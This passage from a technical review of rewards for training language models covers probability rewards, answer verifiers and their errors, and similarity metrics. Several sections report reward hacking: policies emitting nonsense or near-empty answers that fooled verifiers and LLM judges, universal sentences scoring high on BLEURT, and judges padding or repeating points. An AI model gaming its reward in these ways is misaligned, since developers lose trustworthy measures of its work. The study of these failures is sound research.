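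Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that every probability-based reward beat exact match in their main experiments on short answers, but their figures include an exception. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, a second mathematics dataset, exact match scored 38.3 and log-probability 37.9, a difference well within the variation between runs. Part of the improvement on MATH probably came from learning the expected format, since the test accepts only an exact match and the untrained model scored just 21.2.

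Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, compared a right-or-wrong reward with a log-probability reward on the same training data and found a similar near-tie. On mathematics and science benchmarks, the averages were 31.48 and 31.49 per cent respectively. On general benchmarks, the log-probability reward was ahead by 36.4 to 34.6.

### Long answers and vanishing reasoning

Plain probability works poorly as a reward for long answers because it becomes extremely small. Before training, the Llama model gave the tokens of reference proofs an average log-probability of about −1.29. At that rate, a complete 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹², which many programs would round to zero. Even if the program stores the number accurately, the difference in reward between two attempts is far too small to have much effect on training, unless the method rescales the scores in each group.

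Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested this on two datasets of about 50,000 examples each. One contains mathematical proofs, and the other, Alpaca, contains mostly long answers to everyday requests. The table shows perplexity for each kind of training, then the average reasoning length in tokens before and after training with log-probability.

| Model and data | Untrained | Probability | Log-probability | SFT | Length before | Length after |
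|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 | 5.3 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 | 14.2 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 | 16.7 |

On proofs, training with plain probability changed nothing. Training with log-probability matched SFT in all four cases, but the reasoning almost disappeared. The lengths include about five tokens of formatting, so Qwen's 5.3 tokens on proofs amount to no reasoning. Like SFT, this training effectively taught the model to write the answer straight after the question. JEPO left slightly more reasoning, between 14 and 34 tokens, with almost the same perplexity.

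Perplexity on reference answers is also nearly the same quantity as the log-probability reward, so these results show that the models learned to predict reference proofs. The comparison didn't test whether the models' own proofs were valid.

The reasoning probably shrinks because it initially lowers the reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the untrained model gave the reference answer a higher probability directly after the question than after its own reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, longer reasoning also tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer. Training favours the attempts that score best within each such group, so it favours shorter reasoning. On questions with short mathematical answers, the reasoning also became shorter at first, but its length later recovered, presumably because a model can't reliably produce a correct number without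 working it out.

The team tried three ways to prevent the collapse on long answers. Penalising short reasoning and holding the model closer to its starting point both kept the reasoning longer but lowered the log-probability of the reference answers. The team then trained the model a little, before reinforcement learning, to write reference answers after its own reasoning. This kept the reasoning at around 100 to 200 tokens, but the results only matched SFT.

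Tang and colleagues report that JEPO does beat SFT at predicting long proofs. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, Tang's team trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so reasoning may help with long answers if developers can use the extra computation. Alternatively, a proof may already contain most of the reasoning it needs, so reasoning beforehand would add little.

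### Partial credit for a wrong answer

VeriFree, RLPR and the log-probability methods never use the answer that the model would have given. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, bring it back. Their reward, CER for short, considers all the solutions that could have led the model to its answer a, and asks how likely the same solutions are to lead to the reference answer a*. With M sampled solutions s₁ to s_M, the estimate is

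CER(a, a*) = Σ π(a | sⱼ) π(a* | sⱼ) / Σ π(a | sⱼ).

The reward for an answer is the average probability of the reference answer across solutions, with more weight on solutions that make the given answer likely. If the reference answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No", the answer "Quantum physics is not deterministic" gets credit because similar reasoning leads to both. An exact-match reward would give it 0.

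The same property gives credit to some wrong answers. One training question was how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The reference answer is 14. An answer of 14 received a reward of 0.752, the wrong answer 13 received 0.313, and 94 received 0.00004.

Xiao and colleagues explain the credit for 13 by its numerical closeness to 14. But the formula doesn't measure numerical distance, and a counting mistake seems a better explanation. The numbers to be counted are 63, 133, 203 and so on up to 973, in steps of 70. Dividing the distance from 63 to 973 by 70 gives 13, and adding 1 to include the first number gives 14. Someone who forgets to add 1 gets 13 after otherwise correct work. The model likely gave some probability to both answers after the same solutions.

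Seen this way, the credit is useful guidance, because a model that gets 13 needs to correct one step, while a model that gets 94 probably needs a different approach. Yu and colleagues similarly argue for RLPR that "199" is generally a better answer than "1" when the reference is "200". The counterargument is that 13 is still the wrong count, and that a reward that can't distinguish a small slip from a small error in the question's subject matter will sometimes encourage the error. If the number were a drug dose, a nearly right answer might not help the patient. The reward also applies to the whole response, so when it reinforces the good reasoning, it also reinforces the final "13".

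Xiao and colleagues prove that CER, averaged over all the answers the model might give, equals the probability of an exact match. The correct answer usually earns less than 1, which balances the credit for wrong answers. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three equally likely solutions.

| Answer | Chance after solution 1 | After solution 2 | After solution 3 | Overall chance | CER | CER minus average | Exact match minus average |
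|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 | +0.27 | +0.60 |
| 13 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 94 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The average CER is 0.40 × 0.67 + 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.33 × 0, or 0.40, which is the overall chance of answering 14. The two are equal because CER averages over the solutions for each answer, and averaging again over answers gives the average probability of the reference answer across the model's ordinary mix of solutions.

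The theorem is about the average reward, but training depends on how that average changes when the model changes. CER is computed from the model's own probabilities, so a change in the model alters both how often it gives each answer and the reward each answer gets. If training accounted for both effects, it would push the model in exactly the same direction as exact match. To keep training stable, Xiao and colleagues treat the reward as fixed during each update, which leaves out the effect of the change in reward.

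As the last two columns of the table show, exact match makes the wrong answer 13 less likely, while CER with the reward held fixed makes it more likely, because its reward of 0.50 is above the average of 0.40. If the model then stopped using solution 3, the average would rise to 0.60 and training would start to suppress 13. Whether this reversal happens in real training depends on whether the model finds the right answer often enough to raise the average.

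The results are encouraging, but most of the differences are small. After training on general questions, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 52.3 over six benchmarks with CER, 51.8 with a trained verifier, 51.7 with a rule-based checker and 49.5 with exact match. After training on mathematics, it scored slightly higher with the rule-based checker than with CER, 51.1 to 50.8. Training the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model took 67.4 hours using CER with 16 solutions per question, compared with 45.2 hours using exact match.

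VeriFree did worse than exact match in the first of these experiments, averaging 48.4, but better in the second, scoring 48.5 to exact match's 44.7. Zhou and colleagues had found it as good as or better than a verifier, while Yu and colleagues found it worse. Equal average rewards don't guarantee equal results, since the studies used different questions, prompts and models. Grading differences can matter too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that changing only how the final answer is extracted can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points, far more than most of the gaps between these rewards.

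### The model's beliefs decide what is close

Every reward in this group depends on which answers the policy already tends to give. If a model has a strong tendency to call the drug dangerous for young children, it may give "safe" a lower probability after careful reasoning that supports that answer than after muddled reasoning that leaves the question open, and training would then favour the muddled reasoning. Similarly, if a model often confuses milligrams with micrograms, the same solutions will lead it to both units, and CER will give substantial credit to an answer in the wrong unit.

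The probabilities the model assigns also change during training. A model can raise the probability of a reference answer by memorising it, which increases the reward without improving the reasoning. RLPR's subtraction removes some of this extra reward, because a memorised answer is also likely without any reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the model's average confidence in the reference answers and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro as training progressed. This correlation is reassuring about the average, but two quantities that rise during training will correlate even if the reward is wrong for many individual answers.

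Combining the model's probabilities with an outside check can limit the problem. Xiao and colleagues averaged CER with the result of a rule-based checker, and the average beat CER alone by 0.2 to 0.6 points in all four combinations of model and training data.

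## Checking whether two answers are equivalent

Xiao and colleagues averaged their own reward with the score from a rule-based checker, which is 1 if the candidate means the same as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A program or model that makes this decision is called a verifier. Real verifiers, unlike the imaginary strict checker in the drug example, sometimes reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive).

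### How a rule-based verifier works

Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads. The reference answer is "0.5", and the model ends its response with "1/2" in a box. A rule-based verifier first extracts the final answer, usually by looking for a marker such as the box. It then normalises the answer, or puts it into a standard form, for example by removing spaces and formatting commands, and compares the result with the reference answer.

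A verifier that only compares strings rejects "1/2" when the reference answer is "0.5", although the two are equal. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a more thorough verifier that compares strings, then numerical values, and then algebraic forms using SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. It would accept "1/2" at the second comparison.

Xin audited four verifiers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was a false negative. The verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewritten answers. Two of them were the software library Math-Verify with different settings, and they disagreed on about half of the answers. Most of the rejections had little to do with mathematics. With Math-Verify's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures, and a full stop after a correct expression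 could cause a rejection.

The test added stray full stops more often than real models do, so these percentages don't show how often the verifiers fail in training. They also aren't strictly comparable with each other, because Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of rewriting it is claimed to handle.

The audit also found a false positive in the verifier that compares numerical values. It accepts a number a for a reference r if

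|a − r| / |r| ≤ 0.0001.

Whenever the checker reached a verdict on an answer that was off by one, it accepted the answer if the reference was 10,000 or more and rejected it if the reference was smaller. For example, it correctly rejected 101 when the reference was 100, but it accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000, even though 10,001 is wrong if the question asks for a count.

### Letting a model decide

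Rules fail more often when equivalence depends on meaning. In the earlier question about quantum physics, no comparison of strings or symbols will match "Quantum physics is not deterministic" with the reference answer "No". A model-based verifier is a language model that takes both answers as input and outputs whether they agree.

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced General-Verifier, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that checks whether two answers are equivalent. A program first extracts the short final answer from the response. General-Verifier then reads the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, writes out its reasoning, and ends with "true" or "false". It learned from the verdicts of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that would have been too expensive to use throughout the reasoning model's training.

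In one example, the question asks how much work it takes to push a box, and the reference answer is "4.9 J". A model answered "4.9 N·m". This is correct because a joule is a newton metre, but the rule-based verifier rejected it, while General-Verifier accepted it. The verifier needs the question to judge this answer because newton metres also measure torque, which is not normally given in joules.

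General-Verifier agreed with Gemini on 78.7 per cent of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, and the rule-based verifier agreed on 22.2 per cent. The comparison measures only false negatives, so a verifier that accepted every answer would score 100 per cent. General-Verifier also had an advantage because it had learned from Gemini's verdicts.

The reward used by Ma and colleagues still depends slightly on similarity in form. They subtract 0.05 for each unit of difference in length between an accepted answer and the reference, up to 0.5. If length is counted in words, "No" gets a reward of 1 and "Quantum physics is not deterministic" gets 0.8.

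### How often verifiers are wrong

Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) measured both for three rule-based verifiers on four mathematical datasets, using GPT-4o to decide which answers were correct. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's decisions and largely agreed with them.

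The verifiers' precision was about 99 per cent or higher. Average recall was 86 per cent for a verifier that mainly compares strings, and 92 to 93 per cent for two that can also interpret mathematical notation. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° when the reference answer was π/4. On general science questions, recall was only 35 to 58 per cent. Recall also fell as the models answering the questions became stronger, because stronger models solved harder problems whose answers can take more complicated forms.

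Model-based verifiers can produce many more false positives than rule-based ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared the two types on 500 mathematics answers. The rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones, including 0.028672 where the reference was the equivalent fraction 448/15625. The LLM verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a malformed solution to a sum that the model had copied incorrectly. Those 168 are 33.6 per cent of all 500 answers, so the LLM verifier must have accepted an even larger share of the wrong ones.

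Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while LLM judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. One exception is a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones.

### What the errors do to training

Suppose a model gives four answers to the coin question: "0.5", "1/2", "1/2" and "1/3". A verifier that compares strings rewards only the first, so GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. Training then penalizes the two correct "1/2" answers as strongly as the wrong "1/3". With an accurate verifier, the three correct answers would each get an advantage of 0.58, and "1/3" would get −1.73.

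The damage may be small if the model learns to write decimals. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. But if every correct answer in a group is a fraction, the whole group scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

When errors are random, a simple formula predicts their effect. If a verifier accepts a share f₊ of wrong answers and rejects a share f₋ of correct ones, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong answer by

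J = 1 − f₊ − f₋.

In theory, the model learns more slowly as J falls towards 0, learns nothing at 0, and learns to be wrong below 0. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85 per cent without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 per cent of the rewards were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

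*TinyV* (2025) traces false negatives mainly to ordinary language in the answer or the reference, and uses a small model to recheck answers that the rules reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, this recheck raised the average benchmark score from 51.82 to 54.46 and made each training step 6 per cent longer. The small model's false-positive rate is not known.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a similar two-stage verifier, in which rules check each answer first and a model rechecks the ones the rules reject. In the table, the scores for the two mathematical datasets are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the score for general science comes from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

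| Training data | Untrained | Rules only | Rules, then General-Verifier | Rules, then their own fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

General-Verifier helped most in general science, where the rules had missed more than half of the correct answers. On DeepScaleR, a small model not trained as a verifier did equally well, scoring 57.3.

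The last column is more surprising. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned that verifier to judge equivalence, which improved its precision and recall on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o judged more and more answers wrong. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. The table gives the best score from each run, so it understates how bad the model eventually became.

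A fixed test set contains few answers like these, so a verifier can do well on it and still have a weakness that the policy will learn to exploit. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are therefore much more dangerous than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers made a verifier accept any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent.

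Verifiers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning may be safer. When Huang and colleagues trained with one, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. They recommend these verifiers where rules miss too many correct answers, but the evidence from training comes from a single run.

Developers can't detect false positives from the reward alone, because it can rise either when answers improve or when the verifier accepts more wrong ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows more generally that the information available during training is usually not enough to identify accepted errors, so developers need an independent audit of a sample of answers. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o for this.

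The smaller differences between verifiers need more testing on models other than Qwen. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of them, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models given random rewards improved little or got worse. If random rewards can help Qwen that much, a gain of two or three points is weak evidence that one verifier is better than another.

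### Judges that accept near-empty answers

An LLM judge can accept a response that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to brief introductory phrases with no solution, and the judge kept marking them correct even though it had the reference answer. Many other judges, including leading commercial models, also accepted near-empty responses, and larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting them.

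Zhao and colleagues responded by retraining the judge. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually introduces the solution without solving anything, labelled these sentences "no", and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The two retrained judges accepted almost none of the near-empty responses in the tests, even though none of those exact responses were in the training data. The smaller judge also agreed closely with people on normal answers, with a kappa of 0.90.

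The tests used fixed responses, so they don't show whether a policy would find another weakness during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a policy against a judge retrained in a similar way. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused before, but a new search found more inputs that fooled the judge.

Zhao and colleagues also found that judges were much harder to fool when they weren't given the question. But a judge given only "No" and "Quantum physics is not deterministic" can't determine whether the two answers agree, so hiding the question would bring back some false negatives.

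### The reasoning behind a matched answer

Even a perfect verifier of final answers doesn't check the reasoning, and neither does the filter in STaR. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 16/65 into 1/5. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives 1/4 full marks, and training then reinforces the faulty method along with the answer.

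Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether rewarding correct answers leads models to rely on their written reasoning. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning short at each point and checks how likely the model then is to give its final answer:

CIR = (1/T) Σ D(pₖ, p_T).

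Here pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first k of the T reasoning tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them. D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. A CIR near 0 means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it started to reason.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether another model can follow the reasoning. The researchers delete the final answer from the reasoning and give the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times.

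They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle, with a program scoring only the final answer. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. In one task, rearranging a table of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a general plan without the intermediate tables.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning first. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, answering directly worked about as well, with accuracy 5 percentage points higher on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. The reward for correct answers didn't distinguish the tasks where written reasoning was useful from those where it was unnecessary.

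Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. A model that depends completely on the invalid method of crossing out sixes would have a high CIR. SR can be low for sound reasoning that refers to numbers in the question without repeating them. The results show that a correct answer is poor evidence that the model used the reasoning it wrote, but they don't show how often that reasoning was wrong.

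A little supervised fine-tuning beforehand helped on eight tasks where both measures had been near 0. The researchers first trained the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, without the final answers. With 64 examples, CIR rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, SR rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65, and accuracy also improved. Adding CIR or SR to the reward raised both measures without any example reasoning and left accuracy about the same. Because the model could have raised SR by copying the question into its reasoning, the researchers removed restatements of the question, and SR still improved.

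Developers can also train a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, but its scores can again depend on surface wording. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43 per cent of the reward it had gained from such a model.

### Where equivalence is well defined

Equivalence is easiest to check when the question has one correct answer, the answer is short enough to separate from the reasoning, and there are agreed rules for when two forms mean the same thing. Multiple-choice options, numbers, algebraic expressions, dates and names usually meet these conditions, though the reference answer can still be wrong.

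Ma and colleagues started with about 5 million examples from the web and used Gemini to select questions with short answers that a verifier could check, which left about 1 million. They then removed easier mathematics questions and those that Gemini always or never got right, leaving about 230,000. The good results for General-Verifier therefore apply to questions chosen to suit it.

Even short answers can be ambiguous. If the reference is 1/3, whether 12/36 is correct depends on whether the question asked for the simplest form. Xin counts unreduced fractions as equivalent in the audit but elsewhere in the paper calls them "mathematical non-equivalences". Rounding causes a similar problem. If one answer is equivalent to a second, and the second to a third, then the first should be equivalent to the third. But the audit's tolerance rule accepts 10,001 for 10,000 and 10,002 for 10,001, while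 rejecting 10,002 for 10,000.

Longer answers rarely meet the conditions. One summary of a report on a factory fire might give the cause and the cost, while another gives the number of injuries and the date of reopening. Both can be accurate and useful even though they contain different facts. A verifier that requires the same content would reject a good summary, while one that checks only for contradictions would accept any true sentence about something else.

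Two doctors can recommend different exercises for the same back pain and both be right, and two essays can argue opposite sides of a question and deserve the same mark. A judge of such work has to decide how good it is, and agreement with a reference answer is at most part of that decision. Probability rewards such as VeriFree don't need a verifier, but they still favour reasoning that leads to one stored answer.

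## What models learn to exploit in a similarity score

A similarity measure can rank ordinary outputs well and still be a poor reward, because training changes which outputs it has to rank. Goodhart's law describes this problem. Reinforcement learning researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward in ways that don't improve what the reward was meant to measure.

A similarity measure's errors may be rare in a test on fixed texts, but training samples many more outputs and reinforces those that score highly. Suppose one output in a million is nonsense that the measure scores above every good answer. A test on 1,000 outputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. A training run that scores five million outputs will produce about five. If GRPO compares one of them with seven candidates that all score the same, the nonsense gets an advantage of 2.65, however slightly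 it outscores them. This makes the nonsense more likely, so the next case appears sooner.

Training can reach the bad output without this kind of luck if it can get there in small steps that each raise the score a little, such as adding one more item to a list.

### An example without a bug

Suppose customers ask when a shop reopens after a holiday, and nothing in the prompt reveals the day. The reference answer is "opens Monday at nine", "opens Tuesday at nine" or "opens Wednesday at nine", each equally often. The table shows the average scores of three possible answers.

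| Answer | Word F1 | Recall | Precision | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "opens Monday at nine" | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| "opens at nine" | 0.857 | 0.750 | 1 | 0 |
| "opens Monday Tuesday Wednesday at nine" | 0.800 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 |

When every answer names one day, F1 ranks them correctly, giving the right day 1 and a wrong day 0.75, so a test on such answers would not reveal a problem. But guessing one of the three days earns an average of (1 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3, or 0.833, while leaving the day out always earns 0.857. If a GRPO group contains "opens at nine" and one answer for each day, "opens at nine" gets an average advantage of 0.17 and each of the others gets −0.06. Training therefore teaches the model to leave out the day, which is what the customer wanted to know.

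If the model has some evidence about the day, and its best guess is right with probability p, naming that day gives an expected score of 0.75 + 0.25p. This exceeds 0.857 only when p is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The threshold depends on the length of the sentence, and is 9/19, or about 47 per cent, for a ten-word sentence with one uncertain word. Neither threshold depends on how much it would inconvenience a customer to turn up on the wrong day.

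Of the other measures, recall favours listing all three days, precision favours leaving the day out, and exact match favours naming one day, even though that day is wrong two times out of three. "I don't know which day" would be an honest answer, but it shares no words with any reference, so it scores 0 on all four measures.

### Sentences that match any reference

Gehrmann recounts that models trained on early rewards based on word overlap wrote relevant words but not fluent sentences, and that metrics which compare meaning greatly reduced this problem. But learned metrics can have other, worse problems, as Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*.

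They trained translation models in the usual way and then continued with minimum risk training, using one metric at a time as the reward and 12 candidates per sentence. The table shows how each reward changed the scores for English-to-German translation, measured when the rewarded metric was at its highest. UniTE is another learned metric. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that a positive score became negative.

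| Metric used for training | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | +4.3% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | −32% | −12% | −0.4% | +3% | +19% |

The model trained on BLEURT had largely stopped translating. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced one of two German sentences that differ only in a capital letter. Both praise a hotel's location and staff and include a garbled word for "helpful". BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." LLM judges that accept near-empty answers have a similar weakness, since the same response can earn a high score on almost any question.

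Yan and colleagues trace the hotel sentences partly to the many hotel reviews in the translation data, which made such sentences easy for the model to write. They suspect that BLEURT fails to penalize them because its own training used text from similar sources. Training on BLEURT caused a collapse in translation from English into German and Chinese, but the other metrics stayed fairly steady in translation into English.

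BARTScore, which scores text using the probabilities of a separate language model, had the same kind of flaw. When a German-to-English translation model was trained to maximize it, the model's most common outputs were long repetitions of "Mallorca!". The two most frequent versions made up 278 of the 3,003 translations.

BLEU and BERTScore caused no such collapse, and Chang and colleagues saw no evident hacking when they trained assistants on BLEU. But in the translation experiments, these two rewards hardly changed the models. Yan and colleagues had already selected the starting model for its BLEU score, and further training on BLEU did not improve it. The results are therefore only weak evidence that models would not learn to exploit overlap measures with longer training.

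### Combining rewards and stopping early

Combining BLEURT with a measure that has different weaknesses can remedy universal translations. The hotel sentences have little in common with most references, so BERTScore should give them low scores even when BLEURT doesn't. Yan and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied the outputs were. Entropy is about 11.55 bits when all 3,003 translations are different. It was 6.58 bits after training on BLEURT alone and 11.55 bits when either BERTScore or COMET was added. Both combinations also raised the COMET and UniTE scores.

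The other remedy was to keep some ordinary training on the reference translations. The combined loss was

L = λ L_risk + (1 − λ) L_copy,

where L_risk comes from minimum risk training with BLEURT and L_copy is the usual loss for reproducing the reference word by word. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable while the learned metrics improved. The copying term gives the model a reason to keep translating the sentence in front of it, whatever BLEURT's opinion of hotels. These experiments show that both remedies prevented the collapse. Without human ratings, they are weaker evidence that the translations got better.

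Zhang and colleagues combined rewards too, when they added one for staying in one language to the embedding similarity in their Tibetan experiments.

Stopping early can also help, but developers need a way to tell when to stop. Before the collapse, training on BLEURT alone raised BLEURT, COMET and UniTE more than the mixed loss did, but lowered BLEU and BERTScore somewhat. The BLEURT score then kept rising and peaked after 5,750 training steps, whereas COMET and UniTE peaked after 400 to 600 steps when they were the rewards. Yan and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored highest on its own reward, which for BLEURT was one that had already collapsed. Stopping when BLEU or COMET begins to fall would avoid this.

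### Critiques that multiply and repeat

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used similarity to train a judge, a language model that reads two answers to a question, writes a critique of them and picks the better one. The judge can often pick correctly by guessing because there are only two options. Even Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques in 26 per cent of the cases where it picked the right answer. The researchers therefore also rewarded the judge for agreement between its critique and one written by a person.

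They first compared several ways of measuring this agreement on 49 critiques they had labelled as sound or flawed. A language model extracted the points from both critiques and compared them. Recall, the share of the person's points that the judge also made, was at least as accurate as F1 in every comparison. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and all the points included, recall classified 93.9 per cent of the critiques correctly and F1 classified 85.7 per cent correctly.

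Recall nonetheless failed as a reward. An extra point can never lower recall, so the judge learned to write far too many points. The reward rose while benchmark results got worse. Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also includes precision and so falls when the judge adds points that the person didn't make.

F1 worked for a while, but in longer training runs the judge repeated identical points and its critiques became extremely long. The similarity reward rose, while the judge picked the right answer less often. The paper doesn't explain how repetition raised the score, but it may have inflated precision. If the person makes two points, and the judge makes one of them plus one of its own, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the judge then repeats the matching point and the comparison counts it twice, precision rises to 2/3 and F1 to 0.57. The reward was 1 for any F1 above 0.5 and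 0 otherwise, so repeating that one point would raise the reward from 0 to 1.

BLEU guards against repetition by limiting the credit for repeated word sequences. Wang and colleagues instead told the model that compares the critiques to first check for repeated arguments. They report no results for this check.

They also gave the similarity reward only when the judge had picked the right answer, which limits how much reward a well-matched critique can get by itself. The published benchmark averages are 0.648 with this rule and 0.628 without it, but the first figure covers only six of the seven benchmarks. Over all seven, the average with the rule is 0.634, so the gain from the rule is 0.006 rather than 0.020. The average without any similarity reward was 0.616, so comparing critiques did help in the main experiment, despite the trouble in longer runs.

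Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the reward where no human critique was available. Its accuracy gradually fell as the judge's critiques changed, unless they retrained it at every step on new critiques. But if the similarity score rewards repetition, an accurate predictor of that score will reward it too.

### Lists of emotion words

F1 also does little to prevent padding if extra words don't count as errors. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name, in any words, the emotions of people in videos. The reward was F1 against a list written by human annotators. A program first grouped synonyms, so that "joyful" would get credit when the reference was "happy".

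Merging synonyms into groups was meant to make the measure fairer, but it also removed the penalty for adding synonyms. If the reference is "happy, surprised", the answer "happy" has an F1 of 0.67. "Happy, joyful, cheerful, delighted" gets the same score if all four words belong to one group, and each extra word is another chance to match the reference. The model learned to write long lists of redundant words.

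When a model is uncertain, longer lists can score higher even without synonyms. In the shop example, where the answer was a full sentence, listing all three days got the lowest F1. But if the reference answer is only the name of the day, naming one day scores 0.33 on average, listing all three scores 0.50, and an empty answer scores 0. Listing therefore raises the average score when the answer consists only of the uncertain item, which is roughly the format of an emotion list.

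Lian and colleagues tried three length penalties. Each multiplies the reward by a factor that applies when the answer has more emotion words (m) than the reference (n):

P₁ = 1/(m − n + 1), P₂ = n/m, P₃ = log n / log m.

When the output has six words and the reference has three, the factors are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, but the final scores were 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05, compared with 68.39 without a penalty. The strictest penalty, P₁, also made the reward deteriorate during training, so the researchers prefer the other two. P₂ and P₃ scored almost the same over three runs each.

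P₃ is not always the mildest of the three. If the reference contains one word, log n is 0, so any answer with two or more words scores 0. P₁ and P₂ would both halve the score of a two-word answer.

These scores use the same synonym-merging F1 as the reward, so the long lists may have inflated the unpenalised score, and the small drop with a penalty doesn't mean that the answers got worse. The padding added less than one point, out of a gain of about 5.5 points over a model trained by copying on the same data. An advantage that small can still shape the outputs, because GRPO scales up small differences.

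The penalties also did not eliminate over-answering. On four tests that only required recognising positive or negative feeling, the new model averaged 83.0, compared with 84.2 for the earlier model. Lian and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the new model's tendency to name subtle emotions when a simple label would do. The new model did better on most tests of basic and fine-grained emotions.

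### A trick that the reference answer exposed

Comparison with a reference answer can also prevent reward hacking. *STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to use tools, such as a program that looks up airport data. In one example, the model had looked up San Francisco airport earlier in the conversation, then looked it up again when the user asked for its international code and number of runways.

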